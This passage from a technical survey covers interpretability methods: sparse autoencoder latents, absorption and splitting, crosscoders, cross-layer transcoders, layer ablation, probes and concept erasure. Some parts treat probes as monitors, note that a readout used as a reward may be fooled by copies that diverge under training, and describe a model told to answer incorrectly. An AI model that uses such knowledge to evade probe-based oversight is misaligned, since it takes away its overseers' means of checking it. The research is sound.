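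An example comes from an SAE with about 65,000 latents fitted to Pythia-160M. One latent responds to "the" and another to possessive words such as "whose". Their decoder directions have a cosine similarity of 0.74, but the similarity between their encoder directions, which determine when they are active, is only 0.21. In a sample of text, one was active 316 times and the other 57 times, but they were active together only seven times.

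To test whether the two directions affect the model in the same way, Zhang and Wang added each to the activations on 18 prompts where neither latent was active. Both raised the logit of the word "aim", by 0.56 and 0.61 on average, and they tended to do so on the same prompts. This is good evidence that the directions' effects overlap, but it covers only one output word. With a cosine of 0.74, only 55% of the second direction's squared length lies along the first, and later layers could use the remaining 45% differently.

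Among pairs of latents that look like duplicates because their decoder directions are similar, 21.5% were active on largely separate inputs. In another 15.3%, one latent was active mostly on inputs where the other was active too. The remaining pairs overlapped to varying degrees, so a similar direction alone is weak evidence of how two latents divide their inputs.

### When are two latents the same feature?

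Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, compare three possible tests. *Decoder similarity* is the cosine between the directions that the latents add. *Activation similarity* measures whether they are active on the same inputs:

E[aᵢaⱼ] / √(E[aᵢ²] · E[aⱼ²]),

where aᵢ and aⱼ are their activations and E is the average over inputs. It is 0 if they are never active together and 1 if their activations are always proportional. *Causal similarity* compares how the model's output changes when each latent's contribution is removed from the activations.

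A proof shows that the first two tests can disagree completely, even when the SAE reconstructs every input perfectly. The table applies both tests to some of the cases above.

| Pair of latents | Decoder similarity | Activation similarity |
|---|---|---|
| A general and a specific feature, without absorption (p₁₁ = 0.1, p₁₀ = 0.2) | 0 | 0.58 |
| The same pair with full absorption | 0.71 | 0 |
| A broad latent and one of the four equal parts it splits into, with the same direction | 1 | 0.5 |
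| Two of those four parts | 1 | 0 |
| Two copies of a concept along unrelated directions, with one latent each | 0 | 1 |

The case in the last row matters most for separable copies, which need different directions within a layer but should respond to the same inputs. A search for similar decoder directions would miss a pair of these copies and instead find the four parts of a single feature.

Causal similarity does not answer this question either. If the rest of the network responds linearly, causal similarity equals the activation similarity multiplied by the cosine between the two latents' effects on the output. Two latents that are never active together therefore score zero, even if they would have identical effects on the same input. Zhang and Wang's intervention avoids this problem by adding both directions to the same prompts.

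Suvorikova and colleagues also compare whole dictionaries without forcing each latent to have a single partner. They weight each latent by its average squared activation, then distribute this weight over the latents of the other SAE so that, overall, it goes to the most similar latents possible. If one broad latent splits into four equal parts, a quarter of its weight goes to each. In the absorption example, a third of the general latent's weight goes to the latent that absorbed it. These results hold for small groups of latents in isolation but may change in a full dictionary, where other latents compete for the same matches.

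### Too few latents, curved features and repeated runs

A narrow dictionary can make the opposite mistake and merge two features. For example, an SAE might have only one latent for the general and specific features with p₁₁ = 0.1 and p₁₀ = 0.2. If this latent adds only f₁, it misses f₂ on a tenth of the inputs, and the average squared error is 0.1. Tilting its direction by 22.5° towards f₂ reduces the error to 0.059, ignoring the sparsity penalty, but the latent then describes neither feature exactly. Shi and colleagues list this problem, known as hedging, among the documented failures of SAEs.

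The number of latents an SAE learns for a concept can also depend on how strongly the layer represents other concepts. In the name mover head that Makelov and colleagues studied, both the name to predict and the repeated name affect the output. Their SAEs often learned a latent for each of the 216 possible names to predict, but never more than 22 for the repeated name. When the team weakened the features for the name to predict, more latents for the repeated name appeared.

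Some features are curves instead of single directions, and no particular number of latents is the right one for them. Leask and colleagues cite earlier work in which a group of GPT-2 latents traced a circle for the days of the week. If a feature's values are spread evenly around a circle and only one latent can be active at a time, four evenly spaced latents leave 18% of the squared length unexplained, eight leave 5%, and sixteen leave 1.3%.

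Each doubling of the number of latents cuts the error by about three quarters, so a larger dictionary always reconstructs the circle better. With eight latents, neighbours have a cosine similarity of 0.71, which makes them redundant under Zhang and Wang's threshold of 0.7. Yet each latent covers a different part of one two-dimensional feature. Four latents could reconstruct the whole circle exactly if two were active at once, but their total activity would be about 27% higher than the circle's radius.

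Another way to check whether a dictionary reflects the network is to train SAEs that differ only in their random starting weights and compare their features. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose found that such SAEs learn different features. Suvorikova and colleagues, who cite this result, compared SAEs trained this way in four language models and found that in larger dictionaries, latents with little total activity accounted for a substantial part of the disagreement.

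If two runs divide the same activations differently, the particular division cannot be a property of the network. Makelov and colleagues found many latents for the order of two names, and these were more similar across runs and across training sets than chance would predict. Such agreement is weaker evidence for a division being a property of the network than disagreement is against it, because the training objective can also produce agreement. Absorption, for example, should recur because the objective favours it in every run.

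Good scores do not settle the question either. According to Shi and colleagues, SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting values have scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations. Makelov and colleagues similarly froze the decoder directions at random values. This made SAEs fitted to the sentences about names much worse at editing those names, but they still did about as well as ordinary SAEs fitted to general web text, which suggests that the web-text SAEs had not isolated the names well.

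### Changing the objective

If sparsity on each input causes the problem, a different objective should reduce it. Nested SAEs, also called Matryoshka SAEs, arrange their latents in groups. The first group must reconstruct the activations alone, the first two must do so together, and so on. In the absorption example, suppose the first group contains only the general latent. Without absorption, it misses f₂ on a tenth of inputs, which gives an error of 0.1. With full absorption, it misses both features on those inputs, which raises the error to 0.2. The added error outweighs the reduction in activity unless the sparsity weight λ is above about 1.7. But the first group is a narrow dictionary, so it can still merge correlated features.

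*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) goes further and assigns each specific latent to a more general parent, so that the specific latent can be active only if its parent is. The latent for "short" could then no longer turn off its parent, "starts with S", although it could still weaken the parent's activation.

One study compared four kinds of SAE on GPT-2 Small, each with about 24,000 latents. The tree-shaped and nested SAEs had less splitting and absorption than a TopK SAE, and the tree-shaped SAE also reconstructed the activations better than the other two. The fourth kind, which picks latents one at a time to match the part of the activation not yet reconstructed, had the best reconstruction but more splitting and absorption than the TopK SAE. Accurate reconstruction is therefore a poor guide to whether a dictionary has split its concepts.

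Many latents in the tree are never active, because they depend on parents that rarely are. Some pairs of parent and child are also unrelated. In one tree, a latent for times such as "today" and "morning" was weakly active on words like "Republican" and "Democrat", so a latent for those political words looked like one of its special cases, although the two latents' directions were unrelated.

Jin and colleagues keep the ordinary structure and add a penalty computed over a batch of inputs. For each latent, they take the square root of the sum of its squared activations over the batch, then add up these values for pairs with similar directions. Spreading a feature over two latents usually makes this sum larger than keeping it in one. They weight each pair by its squared decoder similarity so that the penalty doesn't push unrelated latents to merge.

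The running example shows a limit of the method. In 100 inputs, 20 have only the general feature and 10 have both. Before the weighting, the penalty for the pair is √30 + √10 = 8.64 without absorption and √20 + √20 = 8.94 with full absorption. But it is lowest, at 8.26, when the specific latent absorbs 41% of the general feature. The penalty pushes absorption down only while it is above

1/(1 + √R),

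where R compares the general feature's total squared activation on inputs where it occurs alone with the specific feature's own total. Here R is 2. In the SAEs that Jin and colleagues measured, the median was about 82, which puts the threshold at 10%. Absorption was above the threshold in 88% of 4,555 pairs, so the method should help in most real cases. They report less splitting and absorption without a loss in reconstruction.

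None of these methods changes the language model. If duplicates disappear when researchers fit a new dictionary to the same activations with the same accuracy, the network did not require them. However, this inference has limits, because an objective that discourages similar latents could also merge features that are separate in the network.

### Counting latents and counting copies

Suppose an SAE has twenty latents that each respond to false statements on a different topic, such as cities or translations. That count would be consistent with the network having twenty separate detectors, but also with it having a single direction for truth that the SAE has combined with twenty topics, like blue with the three shapes.

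An ablation like the one on "short" could test this. Researchers could remove a probe's truth direction from all twenty decoder directions and check whether the latents still affect the model's verdicts. If the effects all disappear, the latents were probably using one representation. If some remain, the next step is to check whether an edit along one latent's direction leaves the others unchanged. If the directions are nearly parallel, the edit will change the others too, however different their inputs are.

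A count can also be too low. Suppose a network holds two copies of a truth feature along orthogonal directions, and both always have the same activation a. An SAE with a latent for each copy has a sparsity penalty of 2a. A single latent that points halfway between the directions reconstructs both copies with a penalty of √2 · a. Zhang and Wang make the same argument for any two latents with the same pattern of activity. The training loss is therefore lower when one latent represents both copies, and neither a wider dictionary nor another training run changes this.

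An SAE fitted to ordinary text is therefore badly suited to finding the copies that matter when a reward is computed from a readout, because those copies may agree on all of that text and diverge only during further training.

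## Is a feature seen in many layers one copy or many?

Researchers usually fit a separate SAE or probe to each layer, so a feature present in twenty layers is detected twenty times. These detections may all come from a single computation, because every layer of a transformer adds to the same residual stream and later layers can still read a value that an earlier one wrote. Alternatively, several layers may each have computed the feature, or separate weights at different depths may store the same fact.

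### What the residual stream keeps

After layer L, the stream at one token is

x_L = x₀ + o₁ + o₂ + … + o_L,

where x₀ encodes the token itself and each o is what one layer adds. If layer 5 adds a value f along a direction w, the term f·w is part of every later sum. As Shi and colleagues note, it stays there until a later layer adds something that cancels it.

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, give an example of how counting a feature once per layer inflates the total. Two features are present in five successive layers, and from the third layer on, MLPs combine them into a third feature. Separate SAEs for each layer need 13 latents to describe these three features, five for each of the first two and three for the last.

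A value that stays in the stream can still become harder to read. Layers normalise the stream before reading it, and *Mechanistic Permutability* (Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov, 2024) shows that the stream vector in Google's Gemma 2 gets longer with depth. If it becomes three times as long, a value written once has a third of its original strength after normalisation. This may be one reason for a network to write an important feature again.

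A later layer can write the same feature again by *amplification*, reading the feature and adding more of it, or by computing it afresh from something else in the stream. The six neurons that handle "an" probably work in the second way. Shilov and colleagues suggest that other groups of neurons may repeatedly reinforce one or two shared directions across layers. An amplified feature fails the second test for a separable copy, because changing the original also changes what the amplifier adds. A feature computed afresh can survive the loss of the first version.

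### Matching latents between layers

Researchers match sparse autoencoder (SAE) latents between neighbouring layers to find out how many layers a feature lasts. Two teams did this for GPT-2 Small with the same set of SAEs and got very different results.

Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024) compared activations on ten million tokens in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*. They counted a latent as passed on if its activations correlated at 0.95 or higher with those of a latent in the next layer. A latent for panic met this standard in six successive layers. But more than half of all latents appeared or disappeared at each layer, and the share rose to 80% in later layers.

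Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, compared decoder directions instead and required a cosine similarity of only 0.3 for a match. They found a match in layer 1 for 13.2% of the latents in layer 0, and a match in layer 2 for 84% of those in layer 1. Between later pairs of adjacent layers, the share was 60% to 70%.

The thresholds probably explain much of the disagreement. Two directions with a cosine similarity of 0.3 share only 9% of their squared length, so a latent can change a lot and still count as persistent. But a correlation threshold of 0.95 excludes a latent that has only become more specialised. Balcells and colleagues found a latent that responded to "evidence" in court cases, economics and science, and a related latent two layers later that responded only to evidence in court. The network may have kept the general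 feature while the later SAE split it.

They also checked whether the next layer's SAE had missed the features that disappeared. If it had, the missing directions should have appeared in the part of the activations that it failed to reconstruct. They saw no sign of this, and suggest that the features may have split or merged.

In Gemma 2, Balagansky and colleagues paired each latent with one in a later layer so that the SAEs' weights differed as little as possible overall. A language model then compared the written descriptions of the paired latents. Similarity declined gradually but remained substantial for about five layers. The method failed in the earliest layers, possibly because the SAEs there varied a lot in how many latents they activated at once. The number of layers over which a feature appears to persist therefore depends partly on the SAEs.

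In *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) looked for the origin of each latent in Gemma 2 2B. They compared its direction with those of latents in the previous layer's residual stream and in the outputs of the current layer's attention heads and MLP. If only the previous stream has a match, the feature was probably carried over. If only the attention or MLP output has one, the feature is probably new. If both have a match, the layer probably processed an existing feature, which could include amplifying it. After layer 18 of 26, MLPs introduced fewer new features and the stream carried over more. A feature that appears in several of the last layers is therefore more likely to be one persistent signal than several new ones.

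### One latent for many layers

A *crosscoder* replaces the separate dictionaries with a single one. Each of its latents reads from all layers at once,

fᵢ = ReLU(Σ Wₗxₗ + c)ᵢ,

where the sum runs over the layers l, and has a separate decoder direction for each layer. Two appearances of a feature then count as the same if they occur on the same inputs, even when the direction changes.

Lindsey and colleagues fitted a crosscoder to all layers of an 18-layer model. With the same total number of latents, it reached a much lower loss than 18 separate SAEs, which shows that the separate SAEs had learned a lot of the same information repeatedly. But the crosscoder needed about twice as much computation as the SAEs to reach the same loss.

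*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, says that crosscoders show which features persist unchanged and which ones later layers modify. In the 18-layer model, most features seem to be modified to some degree. A typical latent was strongest in one layer and weaker in earlier and later ones. Its direction was more stable across layers than chance would predict but still changed substantially, even where the latent remained strong. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the stream does not simply pass these features along. They caution that a gradual rise in strength could mean either that several layers build a feature together or that one layer forms it and others amplify it.

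Part of the drift seems to come from the MLPs. When the team fitted a crosscoder to the residual stream before an MLP and to the MLP's output, some latents appeared in only one of them and others in both. The shared latents often had quite different directions in each, so the MLP was writing an existing feature in a new direction. This alone doesn't create a second feature, because both directions carry the same value.

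A crosscoder fitted to the stream can't distinguish a value that was written once from one that several layers wrote, because both are present in every later sum. The *cross-layer transcoder* can, at least in principle, because it reconstructs what the MLPs add. Each latent reads the stream at one layer and helps to predict the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones:

ŷₗ = Σ Dₖₗaₖ, for all k ≤ l,

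where aₖ lists the activations of the latents that read at layer k, and Dₖₗ holds their decoder directions for layer l. A feature that one MLP writes needs a decoder direction only for that layer, since the stream carries it from there. A latent with strong decoder directions in many layers therefore represents repeated writing. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, found some latents that write mainly to one or a few layers and others that write strongly up to the last. Most were in between, so repeated writing seems to be common.

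The same team used transcoders to trace an 18-layer model's predictions back to the words in the prompt. They drew a graph in which each link shows how much one latent contributes to another. Anything the transcoders fail to reconstruct appears in the graph as an error, which researchers can't trace further back. The table compares two dictionaries with ten million latents each.

| Measure | Separate transcoder for each layer | Cross-layer transcoder |
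|---|---|---|
| Average number of steps from prompt to prediction | 3.7 | 2.3 |
| Share of influence on the prediction that is traceable to the prompt | 0.37 | 0.61 |
| Share of the inputs to important nodes that comes from latents or words, not errors | 0.78 | 0.80 |

The last row hardly changes, which suggests that the gain comes mostly from the shorter paths. If 78% of the influence survives each step, about 40% survives 3.7 steps (0.78^3.7). If 80% survives each step, about 60% survives 2.3 steps. These rough estimates are close to both measured values, so the cross-layer transcoder seems to explain more mainly because it merges repeated steps, not because it describes each step better.

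One merged path began with the word "Copenhagen", in a prompt that pairs Zagreb with Croatia and asks for Copenhagen's counterpart. The separate transcoders produced a chain of seven Copenhagen latents, each activating the next, while the cross-layer transcoder used only latents in layer 1. However, the longer graph showed Copenhagen and Denmark latents reinforcing each other, and this is missing from the shorter graph. If the model works this way, merging the chain leaves out part of the computation.

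The sparsity penalty encourages such mergers because it depends on the length of all of a latent's decoder directions joined into one long vector. When the penalty is roughly proportional to this length, a latent that writes with strength 1 in each of seven layers has a penalty of √7, or about 2.6, while seven separate latents that each write to one layer have a total penalty of 7. The crosscoder of Lindsey and colleagues adds up the lengths of the individual directions instead, so merging doesn't lower the penalty.

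*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tests a cross-layer transcoder on a small network that computes a logical function in two steps. The transcoder matched the network's output but replaced the two steps with direct routes from the input. A cross-layer latent can therefore combine a cause with its effect, as well as several versions of one feature, so it is weak evidence that the layers it covers all hold the same feature.

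### Removing and reordering whole layers

If several layers write the same feature, a network should still work without one of them. In 2024, Vedang Lad and colleagues deleted single layers from language models or swapped neighbouring ones. The models kept 72% to 95% of their original prediction accuracy without retraining. That year, Qi Sun and colleagues found that models also still worked after some skipping or reordering of their middle layers, although performance fell more on mathematics and reasoning than on other tasks.

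Such tolerance doesn't show that the layers are copies. Suppose layers A and B add A(x) and B(x) to a stream x. The results of the two possible orders are

x + A(x) + B(x + A(x)) and x + B(x) + A(x + B(x)).

Swapping two layers doesn't change the result if neither layer's output depends on what the other adds. A harmless swap is therefore evidence that the two layers work independently, and they may be adding completely different features.

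Balagansky and colleagues used a different method to skip layers of Gemma 2. They took the active latents before a layer, replaced each with its match in the next SAE, and used those matches to rebuild the stream. From the tenth layer on, skipping any single layer caused little loss. But in later layers, matching worked no better than reusing the previous SAE's reconstruction unchanged. The experiment mainly shows that a single late layer changes the stream very little, at least on ordinary text.

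Averages over ordinary text are also a poor guide to rare or difficult predictions. Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, found that a small part of a model, mostly in its early layers, can reproduce the full model's predictions for the most likely words. The rest of the model may still matter for less likely words.

Removing too much at once can also give misleading results. In the experiment on "an", removing nearly all the MLP neurons in the six layers gave a median KL divergence of 3.15, compared with 4.99 for removing the six neurons alone. Presumably some of the other neurons make the wrong words more likely once the six are gone, so removing them too undoes some of the damage. A test that removes whole layers could therefore make the six neurons look less important than they are.

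Removing layers seems to damage long reasoning more than any other ability. Keyu Wang and colleagues reported in 2025 that removing even one or two layers could ruin a model's performance on problems that require long chains of reasoning, while its scores on knowledge questions stayed about the same. Small errors can accumulate over a long answer. If removing a layer adds a 0.1% risk of a fatal mistake at each token, 99% of ten-token answers would avoid such a mistake, but only 14% of 2,000-token answers would. So a layer that looks redundant on a multiple-choice exam can still be necessary for long reasoning.

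### Facts that a model has to learn twice

The clearest evidence for copies at different depths comes from questions that combine two facts. To complete "The birthplace of Ann's husband is", a model has to identify the husband and then recall where he was born. If it doesn't write out the husband's name first, it has to recall his birthplace in later layers than the ones that identify him. Those later layers have their own weights, so the model can't use a birthplace stored only in the early layers, which have already run by the time it identifies the husband.

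In 2024, Boshi Wang and colleagues tested this by training small transformers from scratch on invented facts. The training data contained single facts and some questions that combined two. After very long training, the models could answer new two-step questions if both facts had appeared in other two-step questions. They failed if they had seen the facts only on their own, even though they could recall each one.

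The team traced the first lookup to the lower layers and the second to the upper ones. Training a model on a fact by itself does not reward storing that fact in the upper layers as well. To test this explanation, the researchers made the upper layers use the same weights as the lower ones. The models then began to generalise to facts they had seen only in isolation, which is good evidence that the missing second copy had caused the failure.

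Larger pretrained models show signs of the same limitation. Eden Biran and colleagues (2024) took activations from a later layer, where a model had computed the intermediate answer, and inserted them into an earlier layer to be processed again. At least one such insertion produced the right answer in up to 66% of the cases that a model had originally got wrong. The early layers seem to have contained knowledge that the late layers lacked. The 66% figure is somewhat inflated because the researchers tried many pairs of layers and counted a case as a success if any pair worked.

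When a model stores a fact in both its lower and upper layers, the two versions are nearly separable copies. Each has its own weights, and different behaviour can depend on each. If a developer changed a person's birthplace only in the lower layers, the model could give the new birthplace when asked directly but still use the old one in the second step of a longer question. The developer would have to measure whether a particular edit has this effect, because the answer to a direct question may depend on both versions.

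It is less clear that a model needs to store a general concept such as truth twice. Once an early layer has computed whether a statement is true, the residual stream carries the result to all later layers. But early layers can't do this for some statements, such as "The capital of the country where Mozart was born is Vienna", because the model first has to identify the country. Training on many such statements could favour a second truth detector in the later layers, although none of these experiments tested this.

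Methods that divide up a network's weights instead of its activations may be better suited to counting stored copies. Shi and colleagues describe a method that splits weight matrices into simple components. In a model with 67 million parameters, about 6,500 to 7,000 components remained in use whether the researchers allowed half or four times as many components as in their main run. In transcoders for the same model, by contrast, the number of latents in use grew with the size of the dictionary. Each component belongs to a single weight matrix, so a fact stored at two depths should appear as at least two components.

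### Erasing a feature to see whether it returns

To distinguish most of these cases, a researcher can erase the feature at the first layer that writes it and check whether it reappears in later layers. The table shows four invented networks in which layer 5 writes a feature with strength 1 and layer 12 responds in different ways.

| What layer 12 does | Strength at layer 20 in the intact network | Strength at layer 20 after erasing the feature at layer 5 |
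|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0 |
| Reads the feature and adds the same amount again | 2 | 0 |
| Computes the feature again from the words | 2 | 1 |
| Computes it from the words only if it is missing | 1 | 1 |

If the feature returns after a complete erasure, the network must have a second source for it, but that doesn't make the second version a separable copy. In the third network, layers 6 to 11 can use only what layer 5 wrote, but every layer after 12 reads the sum of both versions. To show that the versions are separable, the researcher also has to find behaviour that depends on only one of them.

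Laptev and colleagues ran a short-range version of this test at layers 6, 12 and 18 of Gemma 2 2B. They removed a latent's closest match from the previous residual stream, or from the attention or MLP output, and checked whether the latent switched off at the end of the layer. Removing one source had less effect when others were also active, so some features reached the end of the layer by more than one route. Because the test covers only one layer at a time, it can't show whether a feature returns ten layers later. In a separate experiment, changing matched latents in many layers suppressed a topic in the model's text better than changing them in one layer, as one would expect if later layers restore part of what an early edit removes.

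A test of this kind on truth would need a separate probe for each later layer, because the feature's direction may change from layer to layer. The researcher would also have to erase the feature at every token that carries it. Otherwise, attention can copy it back from a token the edit missed, and the feature may return without being computed a second time.

The effect of erasing a feature also depends on the SAE used to erase it. Cho and colleagues deleted latents that each respond to a single word, which lowered the model's logit for that word in 178 of the 208 layers they tested across several models and SAEs. With LlamaScope, a public collection of SAEs, the word still returned to within a factor of two of its original rank 96% to 98% of the time. The damage was more lasting with two other families of SAEs. Cho and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from how the SAEs were trained.

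Whether a feature seems to return after it is erased can depend on the dictionary used to erase it, possibly because a latent captures only part of the feature and later layers amplify the rest. Researchers should therefore measure how much of the feature remains immediately after erasure before they attribute a later recovery to a second copy.

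## Does a probe read the copy that the network uses?

A probe and the network's later layers take the same activations as input, but the probe learns its weights from labels that a researcher supplied, while the later layers learn theirs from the network's training text. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* that a successful probe shows that information can be decoded, not that the model uses it.

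A probe can read a concept from a layer even if later layers don't use it. An earlier layer may have computed the concept for a step that is already finished, and the result remains in the residual stream. The probe may also be able to compute the concept from other things the network represents. For example, if a network stores two numbers along separate directions, a linear probe can read their sum even if no later layer adds them.

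*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (Sharma, Dawes and Raval, 2026) studied this in two-layer transformers trained on nested brackets such as ([{}]). To close a bracket, the model has to find the most recent one that is still open. Probes could read the nesting depth from the residual stream, with a correlation of 0.67 in the harder versions of the task, but removing the depth directions did not lower accuracy. Blocking the single attention link from a closing bracket to its partner lowered accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points for a random link. Other interventions suggested that attention uses the readable directions to find the partner. So a network may still use a direction even if removing it has no effect.

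Models can also give a wrong answer when a probe can read the right one from their activations. In one task from *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe on the last layer found the correct answer in 74% of the trials the model got wrong, 37 times the rate expected by chance.

### A probe on two identical units

Suppose two units have the same activation a, and a probe gives them weights w₁ and w₂. Its output is (w₁ + w₂)a, so only the sum s = w₁ + w₂ affects its predictions. How the probe divides s depends on the penalty on the weights. The usual squared penalty favours equal weights, as weight decay does for two identical units in a network, so the probe reads half from each. A penalty on absolute values, |w₁| + |w₂|, equals s for every split in which neither weight is negative, so the split depends on the starting weights and the fitting software.

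Suppose that later layers use only the first unit, and a researcher removes the probe's direction from the activations to test whether the network needs it.

| Probe's weights | Units after the removal | Effect on the network |
|---|---|---|
| ½s and ½s | 0 and 0 | Loses the concept |
| s and 0 | 0 and a | Loses the concept |
| 0 and s | a and 0 | None |
| ¾s and ¼s | −0.2a and 0.6a | Gets a weak signal with the wrong sign |

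The four probes are equally accurate, but they would lead to different conclusions about the same network. When a probe weights the units equally, the ablation succeeds even though half of the readout comes from a unit that the network does not use.

Copies in trained networks are rarely identical, and a probe tends to rely more on the copy with the larger activation. If one unit's activation is a and the other's is 3a, a probe trained with a squared penalty on its weights gets 90% of its readout from the second unit, and a probe trained with an absolute-value penalty gets all of it from that unit. Neither penalty depends on which unit the later layers use.

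### Erasing a concept to count its directions

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced iterative null-space projection, the idea behind Ying and colleagues' search for five truth directions. Each round fits a linear classifier with weights w and replaces every activation vector x with

x − (w · x)w/‖w‖²,

which sets that classifier's readout to zero. The rounds continue until no new linear classifier does better than guessing.

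Ravfogel and colleagues tried to remove gender information from GloVe word vectors. Before erasure, a linear classifier separated male-leaning from female-leaning words perfectly. After 35 rounds of erasure, linear accuracy fell to 49.3%, but a small nonlinear network still reached 85.0%. They used 300 classifiers to remove gender information from BERT's text representations, and concluded that this information spans dozens to hundreds of orthogonal directions.

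This does not mean that GloVe holds dozens of copies. The team had labelled the words by their position along a single direction, the difference between the vectors for "he" and "she". The other directions all predicted these labels because they correlate with that one. For example, words for sports or family members may lean towards one gender, so directions for those topics would help predict the label. A probe for truth could similarly find separate directions for familiar wording, common facts and plausibility.

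As may have happened with the five truth directions, correlated noise can also add rounds. Jin, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension*, give an example with two activations,

(S + aN, N),

where the label depends only on S, and N is independent noise. The best probe subtracts the noise, so its weights are proportional to (1, −a). Removing this direction leaves one readable quantity, aS + (1 + a²)N, which still contains S unless a is zero. The procedure therefore needs one round if a = 0 and two otherwise, although the network represents S only once in both cases. In a similar test with eight activations and a concept made of two numbers, the count rose from two to eight when the researchers mixed the activations in a way that preserved all the information.

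The count can also be too low. If the probe weights the two identical units above equally, one round of removal sets both to zero.

### One edit that removes everything linear

*LEACE* (2023) shows why so many rounds are unnecessary. It proves that no linear classifier can achieve a lower loss than a constant guess if and only if every class has the same average activation. For a concept with two values, such as true and false, it is therefore enough to remove the difference between two averages. Let δ be that difference, μ the overall average and Σ the covariance matrix of the activations, which describes how they vary together. The smallest edit that does this is

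x − δ · (δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)) / (δᵀΣ⁻¹δ).

The edit measures the concept along Σ⁻¹δ, which corrects for correlated noise as a good probe does, and subtracts it along δ, the direction in which the classes differ. In the example with S and N, one step removes S and leaves (aN, N). For any two-valued concept, the edit removes a single dimension, no matter how many copies the network holds.

The paper compared the two methods on BERT, using 18 parts of speech. LEACE removed 17 dimensions, while 20 rounds of iterative projection removed 360, nearly half of the total, and a classifier could still do better than guessing. The methods also gave different results for where BERT depends on parts of speech. Iterative projection did the most damage at layer 6 and LEACE at layer 11, while probes identified parts of speech best from earlier layers. Some of the damage from iterative projection probably came from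 losing unrelated information. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) had already found that a single projection hid gender about as well as 35 rounds, and that most effects of the extra rounds appeared after gender was no longer linearly readable.

LEACE has limits too. If a unit's activation is 2 or −2 for true statements and 0 for false ones, both averages can be zero, yet the absolute value separates the classes perfectly. More recent methods try to remove such traces:

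- *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) applies a version of LEACE first, then a second projection that makes the whole distributions of the classes similar.
- *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) learns an encoding that is independent of the concept but from which, together with the concept's value, a decoder can rebuild the activations. Supplying a different value to the decoder steers the model.
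- SPLINCE, which *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) describes, removes the same linear information as LEACE but preserves how the activations vary with a task the user cares about.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* also notes that LEACE's guarantee covers the data used to fit it, not necessarily new data. According to *Privacy-Preserving Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding with In-Loop Concept Erasure* (2026), a fixed eraser can also become outdated if the network keeps training, because the network can move the information into directions the eraser doesn't remove. The paper's solution is to refit the eraser every five passes through the data. The same concern applies when a probe's score is used as a reward.

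### Removing what the probe reads and what the output needs

Erasure methods treat a layer's activations as a whole. To compare a probe's readout with the model's behaviour, researchers have to find the parts that each depends on. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (August 2026), Palit, Draye and colleagues used cross-layer transcoders to do this for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. For each prompt, they drew one graph of the latents that contribute to a probe's score and another of those that contribute to the next token. They then removed the latents found only in the first graph, only in the second, or in both. The table gives the results for two of their four concepts in Gemma.

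| Latents removed | Toxicity score (intact: 102.5) | Next token changed | Truth score (intact: 41.9) | Next token changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the probe's graph only | 41.3 | 0% | 29.8 | 25% |
| In the token's graph only | 101.8 | 100% | 41.8 | 100% |
| In both | 36.5 | 38% | 2.9 | 67% |

A toxicity probe's score can fall by more than half while the model still produces the same token, and the token can change while the score stays almost the same. Probes for sentiment and for whether a question requires reasoning showed a similar pattern.

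In both models, the shared latents made up 40% to 64% of each probe's graph, so the paper's description of the two circuits as causally non-overlapping is too strong. The separation is weakest for truth, where the shared latents supplied most of the score. In Llama, the truth probe was only 55.2% accurate, so that case provides very little evidence. The word that follows a complete statement also need not depend on whether the statement is true, so these results don't show that the probe reads a different copy from the one that a true-or-false verdict would use.

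Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tested such verdicts in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, which they had told to answer incorrectly. They ranked SAE latents by how closely each latent's direction matched a truth probe, and separately by how strongly changing the latent affected the margin between "True" and "False". The top 100 latents in each ranking shared 12, compared with 0.6 expected by chance.

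Removing 16 to 54 shared latents changed 13% to 27% of the verdicts. Removing latents that ranked high only for the probe changed 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%. The probe-only latents shifted the readout by 24%, compared with 5% for the shared ones. However, choosing the latents on half of the statements and testing them on the rest narrowed the gap in verdicts. Removing shared latents then changed 12.2% of the verdicts, and removing probe-only ones changed 8.5%.

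Part of the mismatch also comes from the ranking. A latent can point in the probe's direction but rarely be active, and so contribute little to the readout. When the team included activity in the ranking, removing the top 16 latents changed 17.6% of verdicts instead of 6.1%. The probe and the verdict therefore seem to share more than the first comparison suggests. The removals did not make the model more honest. At the smallest set size, 86 of the 90 changes were from "True" to "False", whichever answer was correct.

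### Interventions that work through a dormant route

If changing a direction changes the output, it is natural to conclude that the network uses that direction. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show that this can be wrong. They examined a common intervention that gives an input B the value that another input A has along a direction v of length 1:

h_B + (v · h_A − v · h_B)v.

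Suppose the activations contain two perpendicular directions. The first, d₁, has the value 4 on true statements and −4 on false ones, but later layers don't use it. The second, d₂, would push the model to answer "True" if it were active, but it is 0 on both kinds of statement. Neither direction carries the concept to the output. If v = (d₁ + d₂)/√2, A is true and B is false, the formula gives an intervention that adds 4d₁ + 4d₂. The change along d₁ has no effect, but d₂ goes from 0 to 4, and the model answers "True".

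A researcher would wrongly conclude that v holds the model's representation of truth. The experiment has actually connected d₁, which is readable but unused, to a normally dormant route through d₂. Swapping along each direction separately reveals the problem, because neither swap changes the output. The network doesn't use d₁, and d₂ has the same value on both inputs.

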